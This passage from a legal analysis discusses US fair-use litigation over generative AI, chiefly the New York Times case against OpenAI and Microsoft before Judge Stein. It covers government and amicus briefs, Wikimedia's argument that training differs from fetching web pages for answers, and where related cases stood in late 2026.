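Stein has to follow the Second Circuit's decisions, which favour each side on different points. *Google Books* is the developers' best precedent for copying whole works. *Texaco* allows a judge to count lost licence fees in an established or likely market, and publishers have sold AI licences since 2023. *Hachette* makes it harder to argue that a new format is a new purpose. Stein may find *Ross* persuasive, but the news plaintiffs will need to convince him that ChatGPT competes with newspapers as Ross competed with Westlaw.

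### The US government's brief

The Justice Department told Stein that using copyrighted text to train generative AI should not expose developers to broad liability for infringement, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The government is not a party, and judges decide for themselves what the Copyright Act means. Its support still helps OpenAI and Microsoft, which argue in part that a ruling against them would damage an industry of national importance.

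The Justice Department's position is also hard to reconcile with that of the U.S. Copyright Office, which advised in May 2025 that lost licence fees and market dilution can both count against a developer. A judge can therefore find official support for either side. The Copyright Office's report analyses the evidence in more detail, while the Justice Department can speak for the present administration.

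While its appeal was pending, Ross also pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI to support its case. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled against Ross, though its tool was much less like ChatGPT than the department's concern with generative AI would suggest.

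### Briefs from outsiders

OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive briefs on October 30 and accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". OpenAI chose the 20 briefs itself and, as Rijo notes, left out every brief that supported the news organisations.

Even so, the supporters are varied. The American Council of the Blind filed jointly with library associations and two technology trade groups. Libraries have a direct interest because the ruling that let HathiTrust scan books for search and for blind readers also rests on fair use. Law professors filed too, among them Sag, who had criticised Bibas's ruling in *Ross*. So did two former members of Congress and several writers, including Kevin Kelly and the Pulitzer-winning journalist Ron Suskind. Another supporter, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, has a financial interest in the outcome as an early investor in OpenAI.

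The trade association CCIA argued that developers copy works to analyse them, not for anyone to consume or distribute. The same argument failed in *Ross*, where nobody outside the company read the headnotes either. It can succeed for OpenAI only alongside the point that ChatGPT does many things that newspapers do not. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Authors Alliance mainly urged Stein to reject the market dilution theory.

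The Copyright Alliance urged Stein not to rely on *Bartz*. It has a reasonable argument for caution, because Alsup emphasised that the authors in that case had not alleged any infringing output, whereas the *Times* has.

### Chatbots that fetch web pages

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. On October 29 it asked Stein for permission to file a brief. Rijo reports that Wikimedia agrees that training OpenAI's models was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

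A language model has no information about events after its training data ends. To answer a question about this morning's news, a chatbot runs a web search, downloads some of the pages it finds, and adds their text to the user's question. The model then writes an answer from that text and may repeat some of its wording. The chatbot's developer has copied the pages to answer one question, and each new question can lead to more copying.

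The arguments that won in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* mostly concern training and do not transfer well to chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions. In training, each article is one among billions of documents, and the model can use what it learns for thousands of tasks. A chatbot that fetches an article uses that specific article for what it reports. Someone who asks ChatGPT what a newspaper found out about a mayor wants much the same thing as a reader of the newspaper. If the answer is good enough, that person has no reason to visit the newspaper's site, see its advertising or pay for a subscription.

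For news publishers, this is probably a stronger claim than the one about training. Old articles in a model's training data rarely compete with today's newspaper, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that few people use ChatGPT to recover them. A chatbot that summarises this morning's front page competes with it directly. It also looks more like Ross's product, which offered Westlaw's customers the same service.

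OpenAI still has good arguments about fetching. Nobody owns the facts in an article, so a chatbot may report in new words that the mayor resigned. An answer with two sentences and a link is close to the thumbnails in *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* and the snippets in *Google Books*, while five paragraphs in nearly the same words as the article are closer to *Hachette*. The result may depend on how much of an article a typical answer contains and how often people click through to the source.

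Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free, even commercially, as long as they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms. Wikimedia is therefore an unlikely opponent of copying, which is partly why its brief is useful to Stein. He could accept its distinction between training and fetching, rule for OpenAI on training, and leave the fetching claims for trial. Developers would then be free to train on old articles but might have to pay publishers for access to new ones.

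Some publishers also object to how chatbot companies get the pages. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on October 19, alleging that it had scraped their sites and bypassed technical barriers. US law treats bypassing such a barrier as a separate violation, and courts have generally not accepted fair use as a defense. A publisher with a working paywall may therefore have a claim even if training and fetching are both fair use.

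### Where the US cases stood in late 2026

Stein had not ruled on the motions when Rijo wrote about them on November 2, 2026. These are the main US decisions on fair use for AI training, with the two large motions that were pending that autumn:

| Case | Court | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Delaware trial court | February 2025 | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Northern California trial court | June 2025 | Training and scanning fair use; pirated library not |
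| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Northern California trial court | June 2025 | Fair use, because the authors lacked evidence of harm |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Third Circuit | September 2026 | Not fair use; binding in three states |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Northern California trial court | Heard October 2026 | Pending |
| *New York Times* and others v. OpenAI and Microsoft | New York trial court | Motions filed in 2026 | Pending |

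No appeals court in the table has ruled on a model that writes text. The losing side in New York can eventually appeal to the Second Circuit, and Stein could allow an appeal before trial, as Bibas did. In Ross's case, the Third Circuit ruled more than 19 months after Bibas. At that pace, if Stein ruled in early 2027, the Second Circuit would decide in the second half of 2028.
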